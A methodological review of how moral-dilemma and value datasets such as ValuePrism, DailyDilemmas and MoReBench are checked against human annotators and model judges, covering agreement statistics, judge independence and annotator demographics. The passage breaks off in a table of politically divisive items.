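GPT-4 generated both the dilemmas and the values in DailyDilemmas, so Chiu and colleagues compared them with posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each of 30 posts, they used an embedding model to find the three most similar dilemmas in the dataset. The researchers then judged the 90 pairs themselves and classified about half as similar. Agreement between the two raters was moderate (Cohen's kappa = 0.53).

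This part of the check covers only the dilemmas, not the values. It started from the posts and looked for the most similar dilemmas, so it included at most 90 of the 1,360. The other dilemmas could be less realistic.

To check the values, the team took five posts with closely matching dilemmas. They used word databases to find synonyms and related forms of each value GPT-4 had listed, then searched the top-level comments for them. On average, 60% of the values appeared, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

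The 60% is the share of the model's values that people echoed, so it bears on whether those values are correct, not whether the list is complete. A model that listed only "honesty" would score 100% if a single commenter mentioned being honest, whatever else the commenters raised. To measure completeness, the team would have had to list the considerations in the comments and count how many GPT-4 had included.

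Word matching also produces false matches and misses real mentions. It can count "Honestly, I'd be annoyed too" as raising honesty and miss "she deserved to hear it from you." Common words such as "care" and "respect" will probably appear somewhere in the many comments on a popular post. Chiu and colleagues did not run the same search with values from unrelated dilemmas, which would have shown how much of the 60% was due to chance. On the other hand, each dilemma only resembled its post, so some values may have been missing from the comments because they applied to the dilemma but not to the post.

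Five posts is also a very small sample. If the standard deviation describes the spread across posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 78%, and it applies only to posts selected for having a close match.

### MoReBench: rubrics written by experts

Unlike the Reddit commenters, the experts who wrote the reference points for *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) were trying to cover everything that mattered. This later project, led by the same researcher as DailyDilemmas, pairs each of 1,000 dilemmas with a *rubric*, a list of points that a good moral analysis should contain or avoid. About 59% of the dilemmas call for advice to a person, and the others concern what an AI system should do when it acts by itself. The rubrics contain 23,018 points in total, called criteria.

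Fifty-three people wrote the criteria. About 64% had a doctorate, and the others had a bachelor's or master's degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. They were asked to write 20 to 50 criteria per dilemma. Each criterion had to test one thing, and together the criteria had to cover all the important considerations without relying on a particular moral theory. The writers gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

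A second expert then reviewed each rubric. Reviewers could add missing criteria, split compound ones, merge duplicates, change weights, and remove claims that many moral philosophers would reject. The research team checked the result. But the reviewers had read the first expert's draft, which may have anchored them, as sample objectives anchored the business students. No two experts wrote rubrics for the same dilemma independently, so we don't know how much of one expert's rubric another would reproduce, which would be very useful to know.

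Many rubric criteria are not moral considerations. In one published example, an expedition leader must decide whether to continue towards a summit for medical research after a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. About eight of the 20 criteria name a specific consideration, such as losing research that might lead to new treatments, or the burden on the team if the climber gets worse. Others cover general good practice ("Weighs at least two competing value propositions"), a clear conclusion, or the absence of a terrible suggestion, such as leaving the climber behind. A score on the whole rubric therefore only partly measures completeness.

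*MoReBench* gave 14 models from 2025 half of its dilemmas and asked for reasoning and a decision. GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, judged whether each answer met each criterion. It matched an expert's verdicts about as well as a second expert did. The final answers received 72.3% of the available weight on average, ranging from 63.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 77.6% for the larger of two Qwen3 models. The average was 68.9% on the criteria about identifying relevant considerations, which come closest to measuring completeness. The reasoning that models wrote before their answers scored 55.0% overall.

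Two groups of experts provided a human baseline for these scores by writing essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. They were told to reason like a trained philosopher and analyse all the relevant considerations. The essays averaged 0.53 in one group and 0.55 in the other, about the same as the models' preliminary reasoning, which was of similar length. The models' final answers were roughly 60% longer, which gave them more room to meet criteria.

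The scale of the essay scores is uncertain. The printed scoring formula runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 would mean about 77% of the rubric's weight. But the accompanying text describes a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' scores fit that description, so 0.53 more likely means about 53%. If so, a good essay by one expert misses nearly half the weight of another expert's rubric.

### Giving models the experts' task

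An answer that argues for a decision will naturally leave out some considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) therefore gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric for each dilemma. On 100 dilemmas, they measured how much of each human rubric also appeared in the model's, giving more credit for criteria with larger weights.

| Model | Score of the model's open-ended answer | Human points captured by the model's rubric |
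|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Each model's rubric captured more of the human rubric than its open-ended answer did, by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three frontier models and 25 to 33 for the four small ones. This suggests that a builder who wants considerations should ask a model for them directly rather than extract them from its advice.

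The small models did surprisingly well, though. LLaMA 3.2 has only 3 billion parameters, but its rubrics scored within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6's. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The frontier models led the small ones by an average of 15 points on open-ended answers, but by less than three on rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what the experts identified.

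They may be right, partly because the dilemmas make the task easy. The descriptions average 195 words and often name the main stakes. The expedition dilemma mentions the treatments, the grant funding and the reputations at risk, and the human rubric has a criterion for each. A model could capture all three by paraphrasing the question. A short input such as "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" contains far less information, so these capture rates probably don't apply to ValuePrism's short situations.

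The judge may also have accepted too many matches. For each human criterion, GPT-oss-120b checked the model's whole rubric for any item that expressed "the same underlying evaluative point". A rubric of more than 20 items is likely to include some broad ones, such as considering the effects on everyone involved. The judge could have counted that one item as a match for lost grant funding, extra work for the team and a damaged reputation. The *MoReBench* team had compared this judge with experts on whether an answer meets a criterion, but Zhu and Lazar don't report comparing it with people on whether two criteria make the same point.

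#### The missing control

A control would show how much credit a list gets without considering the particular dilemma. Zhu and Lazar report none. Suppose that a generic rubric, suitable for any dilemma, would capture a share $g$ of the human points, and that a model's rubric captures a share $c$, including all of those. The model's share of the points that require attention to the dilemma is then

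$$\frac{c - g}{1 - g}.$$

| Credit for a generic rubric ($g$) | LLaMA 3.2 3B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 89% |
| 50% | 62% | 78% |
| 75% | 25% | 56% |

If the generic rubric earned 75%, Claude would capture more than twice as many of the remaining points as LLaMA. Raw scores can therefore be nearly equal even when the models differ greatly in what a user would care about.

Three substitutes for the model's rubric would help to settle this:

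- a rubric that the same model wrote for a different dilemma
- a fixed rubric with items such as "considers everyone affected" and "weighs short-term against long-term effects"
- the text of the dilemma itself, to see how many human points it already contains

In *MoReBench*, about 7,200 verdicts from GPT-oss-120b cost $1.91. At that price, running the judge for each control on 100 dilemmas would cost less than a dollar.

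Zhu and Lazar also compared human and model points with an embedding model, which gave a much lower figure. Across all 500 public dilemmas, after merging near-duplicates on each side, only 53.5% of the human points had a counterpart in the models' rubrics at a similarity threshold of 0.70. That threshold is too strict, because when GPT-5.4 read pairs of criteria in context, a third of the 5,181 pairs it accepted as equivalent or close had a similarity below 0.70. The real coverage probably lies between the embedding model's 54% and the judge's 80 to 90%, a wide range for anyone deciding whether a list is good enough.

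### What only one side listed

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics, comparing the human rubrics with those of 11 models on 100 dilemmas. They counted a point as unique only if it fell below the similarity threshold for every point in the other rubric and GPT-5.4, given both full rubrics, listed it as unique. They found 5,748 model-only points and 2,542 human-only points, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

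The researchers consider the ratio conservative because they chose the dilemmas with the most candidates for human-only points. The human-only total also looks small when divided among 11 models and 100 dilemmas, at about 2.3 points per comparison, or a tenth of a typical human rubric. That fits the high capture rates. However, a point had to pass both tests to count as missing, and the researchers had instructed GPT-5.4 not to call a point unique if the other rubric had even a partial counterpart. This count is therefore lenient in much the same way as the capture rates.

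List length explains some of the models' advantage. GPT-5.4, which was also judging its own work, had the highest ratio, at 4.44 to 1. In a separate sample of 100 dilemmas, it wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with 23 for the human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the experts and had the lowest ratio, at 1.63 to 1.

#### Considerations and advice on reasoning

The kind of point matters more than the total. Zhu and Lazar had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, sort the unique points into 11 categories. They give counts for five of these, and subtracting them from the totals gives the other six combined:

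| Main category | Human-only | Model-only |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Role obligations or boundaries | 176 | 173 |
| Six others, including fairness, care and dignity | 385 | 912 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty) | 285 | 829 |
| **Total** | **2,542** | **5,748** |

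In the first three categories, the models' advantage almost disappears, with 1,448 points against 1,330, or 1.09 to 1. Fairness and care are also moral considerations, so it seems more reasonable to include the fourth row, which gives 2,360 against 1,715, or 1.38 to 1. The last two rows account for 80% of the models' surplus.

Most of the points in those two rows are advice on how to reason. Models contributed 816 unique points about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 102 from the experts, and 597 about presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, compared with 103. These belong in a rubric for grading essays but would be padding in a list of considerations. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that one could dispute whether such points are substantive moral considerations. Other points in these rows would help someone make a decision, and models also made many more of these, such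 as separating facts from assumptions (371 against 55) and proposing practical steps (594 against 132).

One dilemma shows what human and model rubrics each tend to miss. A music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the piece anyway. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the journalist's possible conflict of interest as a lifelong fan. It also included a suggestion to consult an editor. The first three points would improve a list, but consulting an editor is a next step rather than a consideration.

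Nobody checked whether the points that only the model listed were correct. The expert may have overlooked an unmatched point, or it may not matter, and measuring overlap doesn't show which. To save annotators' time, a builder could send them only the unmatched points, mixed with some deliberately bad ones, and ask whether each is relevant to the situation.

### How specific a human point should be

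A reference list can also make a model look worse by being too specific. Zhu and Lazar found pairs of human and model criteria that made the same or nearly the same point, and checked the same answer against both criteria in each pair. Answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4% of the time. In one pair, about taking a German shepherd to college, the human version required an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room was both suitable and humane. The model's version required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and the suitability of campus life. The judge decided that an answer met the model's version but not the human one.

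The experts had been told that most good answers should meet each criterion. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against that rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, though their answers had not changed. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that narrow wording had hidden the models' ability.

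Some criteria were clearly too narrow for a test of essays. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist unsure how to proceed, which is unfair because a good essay could easily leave that out. The rewritten version requires the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options and future care.

However, the rewriting removes specific details that are useful for measuring how complete a list is. A patient might not have thought of the therapist's position, whereas almost any sensible answer would mention practical implications. The scores suggest that the rewriting went too far. Among five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, answers met 94% to 97% of the rewritten criteria, compared with 84% to 88% of those that had been general enough from the start and had served as the standard. The new criteria also barely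 separated models, with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scoring 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scoring 89.9%.

Keeping both levels would be better. An annotator could record whether a model's list covers the theme (consequences of refusing treatment) and, separately, whether it includes the specific point (the therapist's position). The percentage of themes covered would show whether a whole area is missing, and the percentage of specific points included would show how much detail the list provides.

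### Which values people and models mention

A list can include most human considerations and still differ from what a model mentions when asked for its opinion. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the values behind people's and models' moral judgements on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. The human judgements came from 51,776 comments, each with a verdict and a reason. They had GPT-4o mini retell each post in neutral language, partly to keep models from recognising it. They then asked models for a verdict and a concise explanation, as many times per dilemma as there were human comments.

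Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models relied on theirs far more heavily:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten most common values combined | 81.6% | 35.2% |

(Each figure is a share of all the values mentioned. The last row uses each group's own top ten.)

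Russo and colleagues also used normalised entropy to measure how evenly mentions were spread across values within each dilemma. It is 0 if everyone mentions the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. The average was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, and the gap was larger for dilemmas on which people disagreed. Models underused values such as inclusivity, convenience and communication.

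The main uncertainty comes from how the team identified the values. They used Kaleido, the model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on ValuePrism, to extract values from both sets of explanations, and relied on earlier human checks of the model. In those checks, people judged whether considerations suited short descriptions of actions, which doesn't establish whether Kaleido can identify the values a Reddit comment expresses. Given a comment, it may well produce values that GPT-4 would associate with the subject, including some that the commenter never had in mind. Reddit comments also vary more in wording than model explanations, so extraction errors could make people's values look more diverse than they are.

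Kaleido produced 3,783 different value expressions. The team grouped them by similarity into 73 clusters, and GPT-4o mini named each cluster. Five annotators then independently moved misplaced expressions and merged overlapping clusters, which left 60 values. Four of the five proposed the same final set. This is good evidence that the clusters make sense, but the annotators checked only how the expressions fitted together, not whether Kaleido had extracted the right ones. A direct check would have people read a few hundred comments and model explanations, write down the values in each, and compare their lists with Kaleido's output for both the comments and the explanations.

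The comparison is also between a crowd and individual models that each answer repeatedly. Thousands of people would probably mention a wider range of values than one model answering the same prompt many times, even if the model could list every value when asked. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that it could list many more than it mentions by default.

Russo and colleagues found that prompting can make models rely less on the same few values. When they gave models sets of values sampled from what people mention on each topic, the top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. After generating a list, a builder could similarly ask the model to check the situation against values that people often raise on that topic and to add only those that apply.

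## Replacing crowdworkers with a few trained annotators or with other models

The two ValuePrism studies cost more than $8,000 and used hundreds of people. Two datasets from 2026 used cheaper checks. Two trained annotators read a sample of one dataset, and language models screened every item in the other. For both datasets, a model started with a value and wrote a situation around it, the reverse of ValuePrism's approach. The checks tested whether the situation reflected that value.

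### Two trained annotators

To get situations that raise many different values, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had GPT-4o rewrite 1,194 existing scenarios as casual requests for advice. Each version was meant to stress one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security or achievement, without naming it. In the prompt's example, a forecast of a failed corn crop becomes a message from someone wondering whether to warn local stores, which is meant to express concern for people in general.

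This produced 4,941 scenarios. Two trained annotators read 202 of them and answered four yes-or-no questions about each.

| Criterion | What the annotators judged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human validity | Could a person realistically face this? | 0.603 |
| Value appropriateness | Is the text emotionally and morally appropriate to the intended value? | 0.527 |
| Information repetition | Does the new version reword or repeat the original's information several times? | −0.005 |
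| Specificity | Does it contain elements relevant to paraphrasing the original? | Undefined |

Rakshit and colleagues report these agreement figures but no approval rates, so it isn't clear how many scenarios passed. A kappa of 0.527 could mean that both annotators approved 95% of the scenarios and agreed on about 96%, or that both approved 60% and agreed on about 77%. A builder would use the first dataset but probably not the second.

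The two lowest entries may understate agreement, since kappa is a poor measure when nearly all the answers are the same. On specificity, both annotators gave the same answer for every scenario, which leaves kappa undefined. On repetition, kappa would be exactly −0.005 if each annotator gave the unusual answer once, for different scenarios, but random answers would also produce a kappa close to zero. The repetition question is also unclear, because a paraphrase is supposed to reword the original, so "yes" could be praise or a complaint. The stated average kappa of 0.597 doesn't clarify the results, because the three available values average 0.375.

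The result for value appropriateness is still encouraging. ValuePrism's crowdworkers barely agreed on which items were bad (kappa 0.04), while these two annotators often objected to the same items. Training probably helped, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. However, the annotators judged only the fit between a text and one given value, not what else bears on the situation.

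Trained annotators can also look for omissions. In *Measuring Human and AI Values based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 extracted 88 statements of what the writers valued from 20 blog passages. Four graduate students trained in psychology judged about 90% of the statements to be accurate and value-laden. They also counted what GPT-3.5 had missed, and on average put completeness at 93.8%. Each student therefore found about six omissions on average, or one for every three or four passages, whereas ValuePrism's crowdworkers reported something missing 0.35% of the time.

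The students had an easier job than the crowdworkers in one respect, because they could check the statements against a passage. Four annotators is also a small sample. On whether each statement made sense by itself, the students' average was 88%, with a spread of about nine percentage points, so a different pair of annotators could easily have produced a noticeably different figure.

### A filter made of models

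Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used models to screen 1,501 dilemmas. For each dilemma, they picked two values from a longer Schwartz list of 19 and had GPT-5 or GPT-4o-mini write a situation in which the two conflict, plus a short reply favouring each value. GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini then validated the dilemmas.

In one of their dilemmas, someone has been offered a six-month funded residency to produce a series on street vendors. Taking it would mean leaving three older neighbours who rely on this person's help with medication deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins. The intended values aren't stated, so suppose they were self-directed action and dependability, with one reply saying "go" and the other "stay". The filter would work like this:

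1. **Check the conflict.** The validators confirm that both replies are advice and that they really conflict. These do, because nobody can travel for months and also be at home twice a week.
2. **Check the balance.** Both sides must be about equally defensible, and the wording must not favour one. A reply that dismissed the neighbours as a distraction would fail.
3. **Name the primary values.** Each validator names exactly one main value per side. "Self-directed action" for going and "dependability" for staying would match the intended pair.
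4. **Add secondary values.** Each validator may name up to four more per side, such as achievement for going and caring for staying. Any value not named counts as absent.
5. **Combine the labels.** A majority vote settles each value's score. The dilemma is discarded if either side's primary value fails to match the intended pair or isn't clearly expressed.

This is a sensible way to remove muddled dilemmas, but it can also remove good ones. For example, if the intended value for staying were caring and the validators chose dependability, the dilemma would be removed even though both are good reasons to stay.

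A pass shows that the generator and the validators use the same name for what the text expresses. Such agreement can be easy, since the dilemma describes the residency as "completely self-directed". A pass doesn't show that the label is the best description of what is at stake, or that the list is complete. For example, the street vendors have an interest in how the series portrays them, but the dilemma doesn't mention it, and no step in the filter checks whether anyone's interests are missing.

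#### When the models overlook the same things

If the generator and the validator both overlook a consideration, nothing in the process will reveal the gap. Suppose that each model overlooks a share $m$ of the relevant considerations, and that their oversights have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{share of the generator's gaps that the validator notices} = (1-m)(1-\rho).$$

With $m = 20\%$, a validator whose oversights are unrelated to the generator's would notice 80% of the gaps. At a correlation of 0.5 it would notice 40%, and with identical oversights none. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used OpenAI models on both sides, and GPT-5 appeared in both roles. (Zhu and Lazar similarly had GPT-5.4 help judge rubrics that included its own.)

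Choosing a validator from another company may help less than hoped. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) had people and models judge 500 short cases, with three people per case. When a person or model judged an everyday action wrong, they chose their reasons from ten principles adapted from Ross's duties. The overlap between two sets of reasons is the number of principles in both, divided by the number in either.

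| Pair | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| Two frontier models (from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) | 0.69 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |

The frontier models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though their verdicts matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time. In cases about excuses for not doing something, the models all strongly underused promise-keeping, the principle people chose most often (27% of mentions). So a Google model checking an OpenAI model's list might well not notice that a promise had been left out. The task was to choose reasons for a verdict, though, and models might do better if asked to list everything relevant.

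Majority voting makes omissions more likely. If three validators each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an unusual consideration, at least one will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 22% of the time. A builder looking for gaps should collect everything that any validator suggests and check the additions afterwards. Voting makes more sense for deciding whether to keep an item.

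#### The case for model judges

Human checks can be uninformative too, as with ValuePrism's 97% approval rate. Asking a model to name the main value without help may well be a stricter check than asking a person to click "yes". The model can also check every item, and people can then test its judgments on a sample.

### How often model judges agree with people

Several recent studies include such a test. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues selected 1,000 Russian texts that two models had labeled with the same Schwartz value, then had two people label each text independently. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compares a model's ratings of posts with those of at least four people per post. *The Culture Within* (2026) covers a slightly different question, whether an answer fits a documented cultural norm. Its judges are Gemma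 and Qwen models, which come from different developers.

Rakshit and colleagues also tested a judge built from two OpenAI models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the model that rated their final responses, but that test doesn't cover the filter.

| Study | Question | Human sample | Model and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Which of ten values does the text mainly express? | 1,000 texts, two people each | 78% agreement, kappa 0.76 | 62% agreement, kappa 0.58 |
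| Rakshit and colleagues | Which values does the advice involve, and does it favour them? | Two people; 240 texts in the main paper, 160 in its appendix | Kappa 0.62 | Kappa 0.81 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | How strongly does the response emphasise this value? | 3,060 ratings by 51 people | Correlation 0.48 | Not given |
| *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* | How strongly does the post express each value? | 4,503 posts, four or more people each | Typical error 1.45 | Typical error 1.74 |
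| *The Culture Within* | Does the answer fit the norm? | 105 annotations | 86% and 87% agreement, kappa 0.72 and 0.73 | Not given |

(The typical errors are root-mean-square differences from the consensus rating, so lower is better.)

Agreement is mostly moderate to good, and in two of the studies the model matched people better than people matched one another. Chetvergov and colleagues' data are especially favourable. Their two annotators chose the same value for 624 texts, and the models had also chosen that value for 611 of them. But the team had selected easy texts. The models agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, and the team kept the highest-scoring of those. The models also weren't fully independent, since one was GPT-4.1-mini and Ye and colleagues had trained the other, ValueLlama, partly on ValuePrism, a dataset written by GPT-4.

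The error figures for social media posts should also be read with caution. This measure penalizes large errors much more than small ones, so a model that gives middling ratings can score better than a person with firm opinions. People also see different values in the same post, and *Whose Values?* (2025) treats this as a real difference in perception rather than a mistake, so perfect agreement with any one annotator is the wrong target.

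When a model disagrees with human annotators, the model may be right. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) describes posts in which models found much more moral content than annotators had, and an independent expert sided with the models in most cases. The selection included only such posts, so it can't show how often models find moral content that isn't there.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's data suggest that models may also classify too many values as irrelevant. Participants rated how much emphasis responses placed on various values, from 1 (none) to 6 (very strong). Values that the classifier marked irrelevant to the scenario still averaged 3.2, slightly above "a little emphasis". Treating every unselected value as absent therefore looks too strict, although some people may avoid the bottom of a scale.

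#### Correcting for a strict or lenient judge

An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge wrongly accepts answers or wrongly rejects them. In *The Culture Within*, people accepted 59.0% of the answers, while the Gemma judge accepted 48.6%. When this judge accepted an answer, people agreed 96% of the time. The published percentages imply that people also accepted about 24% of the answers it rejected.

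A builder can use these rates to estimate what people would say about a whole dataset. Let $q$ be the share of items the judge accepts, $a$ the share of those that people also accept, and $b$ the share of the judge's rejections that people would accept. Then

$$\text{estimated human acceptance} = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Here that gives $0.486 \times 0.961 + 0.514 \times 0.241 = 59\%$, as it should. The human sample must include enough of the items the judge rejected. If a judge accepts 97% of a dataset, a random sample of 100 will contain only about three rejections, so it's better to sample accepted and rejected items separately.

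This correction makes the judge's results comparable with people's, but it doesn't reveal considerations that both the judge and the people miss. Finding those still requires some people to write their own lists before they see the model's.

### What to report

A reader can judge a cheap check fairly if the builder reports:

- **The sample.** This means the number of items, how the builder chose them, how many people judged each one, and the counts of "yes" and "no" for every question. An agreement rate of 86% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points with 105 independent judgments, and about three with 400.
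- **The exact question.** For a model judge, this includes the full prompt. Rakshit and colleagues told theirs to leave out any value it was less than 80% certain was a main driver of the advice. That suits their purpose, but the same judge would be a poor choice for finding missing considerations.
- **The judge's independence.** The builder should name the generator and judge, any training data they are known to share, and whether people adjusted the judge's definitions before testing it. It also matters whether the system revised its output to please the judge. When Rakshit and colleagues had a system rewrite advice using their judge's feedback, a second round raised the judge's score from 0.539 to 0.577. In blind comparisons with the original advice, however, people preferred the rewritten version 68% of the time after one round and 65% after two. The drop could easily be chance, but the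 judge's score alone would have suggested a clear improvement.
- **The human-checked subset.** Results for items the judge accepted and rejected should appear separately, along with how well the people agreed with each other and whether they saw the judge's answer first.

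## Whose judgments the annotators represent

Researchers test model judges against people, so even an automated check depends on whose answers they collected. ValuePrism's 81% personal agreement describes the people who took part, and other people might answer quite differently. The participants are also only one of three groups who shape the result:

| | ValuePrism | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|
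| Who wrote the situations | Visitors to the Delphi demo | GPT-4, starting from short actions that people had written |
| Whose writing trained the generator | The authors of GPT-4's training text | The same |
| Who judged the output | Mechanical Turk workers and CloudResearch participants | The researchers, who also searched Reddit comments for matching words |

All three groups can overlook the same things. If the situations rarely involved religious purity, GPT-4 seldom mentioned it, and the annotators seldom thought about it, the lists would pass the checks but still serve people who care about purity poorly.

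### Who wrote the situations

Sorensen and colleagues give no ages, nationalities or other details for the volunteers who typed actions into Delphi. The entries are in English and came from people who had heard of the demo and wanted to try it. Some have an American setting, such as aiding a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851. GPT-4 listed considerations only for situations these visitors typed, so their interests limit which considerations the dataset includes.

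More is known about the people behind DailyDilemmas. Its seed actions came from the Social Chemistry dataset, which draws on two Reddit forums, the "Dear Abby" advice column and a collection of short everyday stories, according to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025). *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) reports that, of the 137 workers who annotated this material, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 55% were women, and 85% were between 21 and 49. Nearly two-thirds had no children.

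These workers influenced which dilemmas exist, because Chiu and colleagues left out seed actions on which the workers expected almost everyone to agree. For example, if the workers thought that almost everyone accepts moving out of one's parents' home before marriage, that action would never have become a dilemma, even though many families around the world would find it a hard one. Workers with higher income and social class also tended to expect slightly more agreement.

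### Who judged ValuePrism

Sorensen and colleagues used CloudResearch to recruit people from marginalised groups as far as they could. The service operates in the United States, so every participant lived there. The paper puts the total at about 613, but the tables for gender, age, politics and religion each add up to 468, and the table for race adds up to 412. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 468 included:

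- 258 men, 201 women and 5 non-binary people
- 241 people who were liberal or leaned liberal, 89 moderates, 93 who leaned conservative and 45 conservatives
- 14 people aged 65 or older
- 228 Christians, 3 Hindus and 2 Muslims

About 28% of those in the race table were Black, roughly twice the share in the US population. Recruiting extra people from smaller groups makes it easier to compare groups, but the overall average then no longer describes the country. The usual remedy is to weight each group's result by its share of the population:

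$$\text{population estimate} = \sum_g w_g\, p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the agreement rate in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share. Here the weights would make little difference. Agreement in the five political groups ran from 79.8% to 82.6%, so any mix of those groups would give an average in that range. Weighting can't help with people who were barely in the sample, though. Two Muslims can't stand in for all American Muslims, and nobody in the study can stand in for people in other countries.

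The paper gives no demographic information about the Mechanical Turk workers, so readers can't tell whether their backgrounds were varied or very similar. The workers' answers produced the two most favorable figures about ValuePrism, the 97% approval rate and the 0.35% rate of missing items. Background should affect approval less than it affects personal agreement, but people also differ in what they can imagine a reasonable person thinking.

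DailyDilemmas had no outside annotators. Chiu and colleagues worried that some dilemmas might upset people, so they themselves made the comparisons with Reddit posts. They acknowledge that Reddit mostly represents Western viewpoints and that its users are unrepresentative in age, gender, wealth and politics.

### What the demographic tests could detect

In most CloudResearch groups with at least five members, agreement was between 74% and 89%. Sorensen and colleagues ran 32 significance tests across eight characteristics, two outcomes (agreement and missing perspectives) and two statistical methods. Two tests had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold. Men were more likely than everyone else to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely than everyone else to do so (p = 0.029).

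Even if no groups differed, 32 tests would produce an average of 1.6 results below 0.05, so finding two is unsurprising. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. That gives about 0.0016 here, and neither result was close to it. The researchers reported no significant differences and said they hoped to run a larger survey.

That conclusion is correct, but readers could easily take it to mean that the groups agree equally. A test can miss a real difference if the groups are small. Liberals agreed with 82.6% of the items, with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, and conservatives agreed with 80.0%, with a standard error of 6.0. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

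$$2.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{3.8^2 + 6.0^2} = 2.6 \pm 13.9,$$

or about −11 to +17 points. The data are therefore compatible with conservatives agreeing much more often than liberals, much less often, or equally often.

The printed errors probably make the study look less precise than it was. They match the formula for one yes-or-no answer per person, although each person gave about 50. How much the extra answers help depends on how similar one person's answers are to each other. If some people say "yes" to nearly everything and others are fussy, 50 answers from one person tell us much less than one answer each from 50 people. For $m$ answers per person with a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

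$$\text{adjusted error} = \text{printed error} \times \sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}.$$

The table applies this to the comparison of liberals and conservatives. Its last column gives the true gap that the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Correlation between one person's answers | 95% interval for the gap | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the printed errors) | −11 to +17 points | 20 points |
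| 0.1 | −2 to +7 points | 7 points |
| 0 | +1 to +5 points | 3 points |

If the correlation were zero, the gap of 2.6 points would be statistically significant. So whether the study found a political difference depends partly on this correlation, which the paper doesn't report but anyone with the individual answers could calculate. It is very unlikely to be zero, since people surely differ in how readily they agree, and it can't be 1, since most people gave a mixture of answers.

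By the same formula, a study would need about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, assuming 50 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1. ValuePrism's study had 102 liberals but only 45 conservatives, and far fewer people in most religious minorities.

#### Gaps may vary more than agreement

Reports of missing perspectives varied much more between groups than agreement did. Among groups with at least 35 members, agreement ranged from 79% to 84%, while the rate of reporting missing perspectives ranged from 17% to 57%. The highest rate, 57%, was among the 35 bisexual participants, compared with 29% among straight participants. Even using the printed errors, the margin of error on that 27-point gap is about 17 points.

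This comparison was found by searching through dozens of groups, so it needs to be tested on a new sample before anyone relies on it. A few people who always typed something in the box could also have raised a small group's rate. Still, it makes sense that judgments of completeness would vary more. Most people can agree that honesty matters, but someone who has been through an unusual situation may know of a consideration that others would miss. If that's right, a varied pool of annotators is more useful for finding missing considerations than for approving the ones already listed.

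### Items that divide people

An average can also hide disagreement about particular items, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Sorensen and colleagues list the six items with the largest political splits:

| Situation | GPT-4's claim | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding a fugitive in 1851 Pennsylvania | Duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
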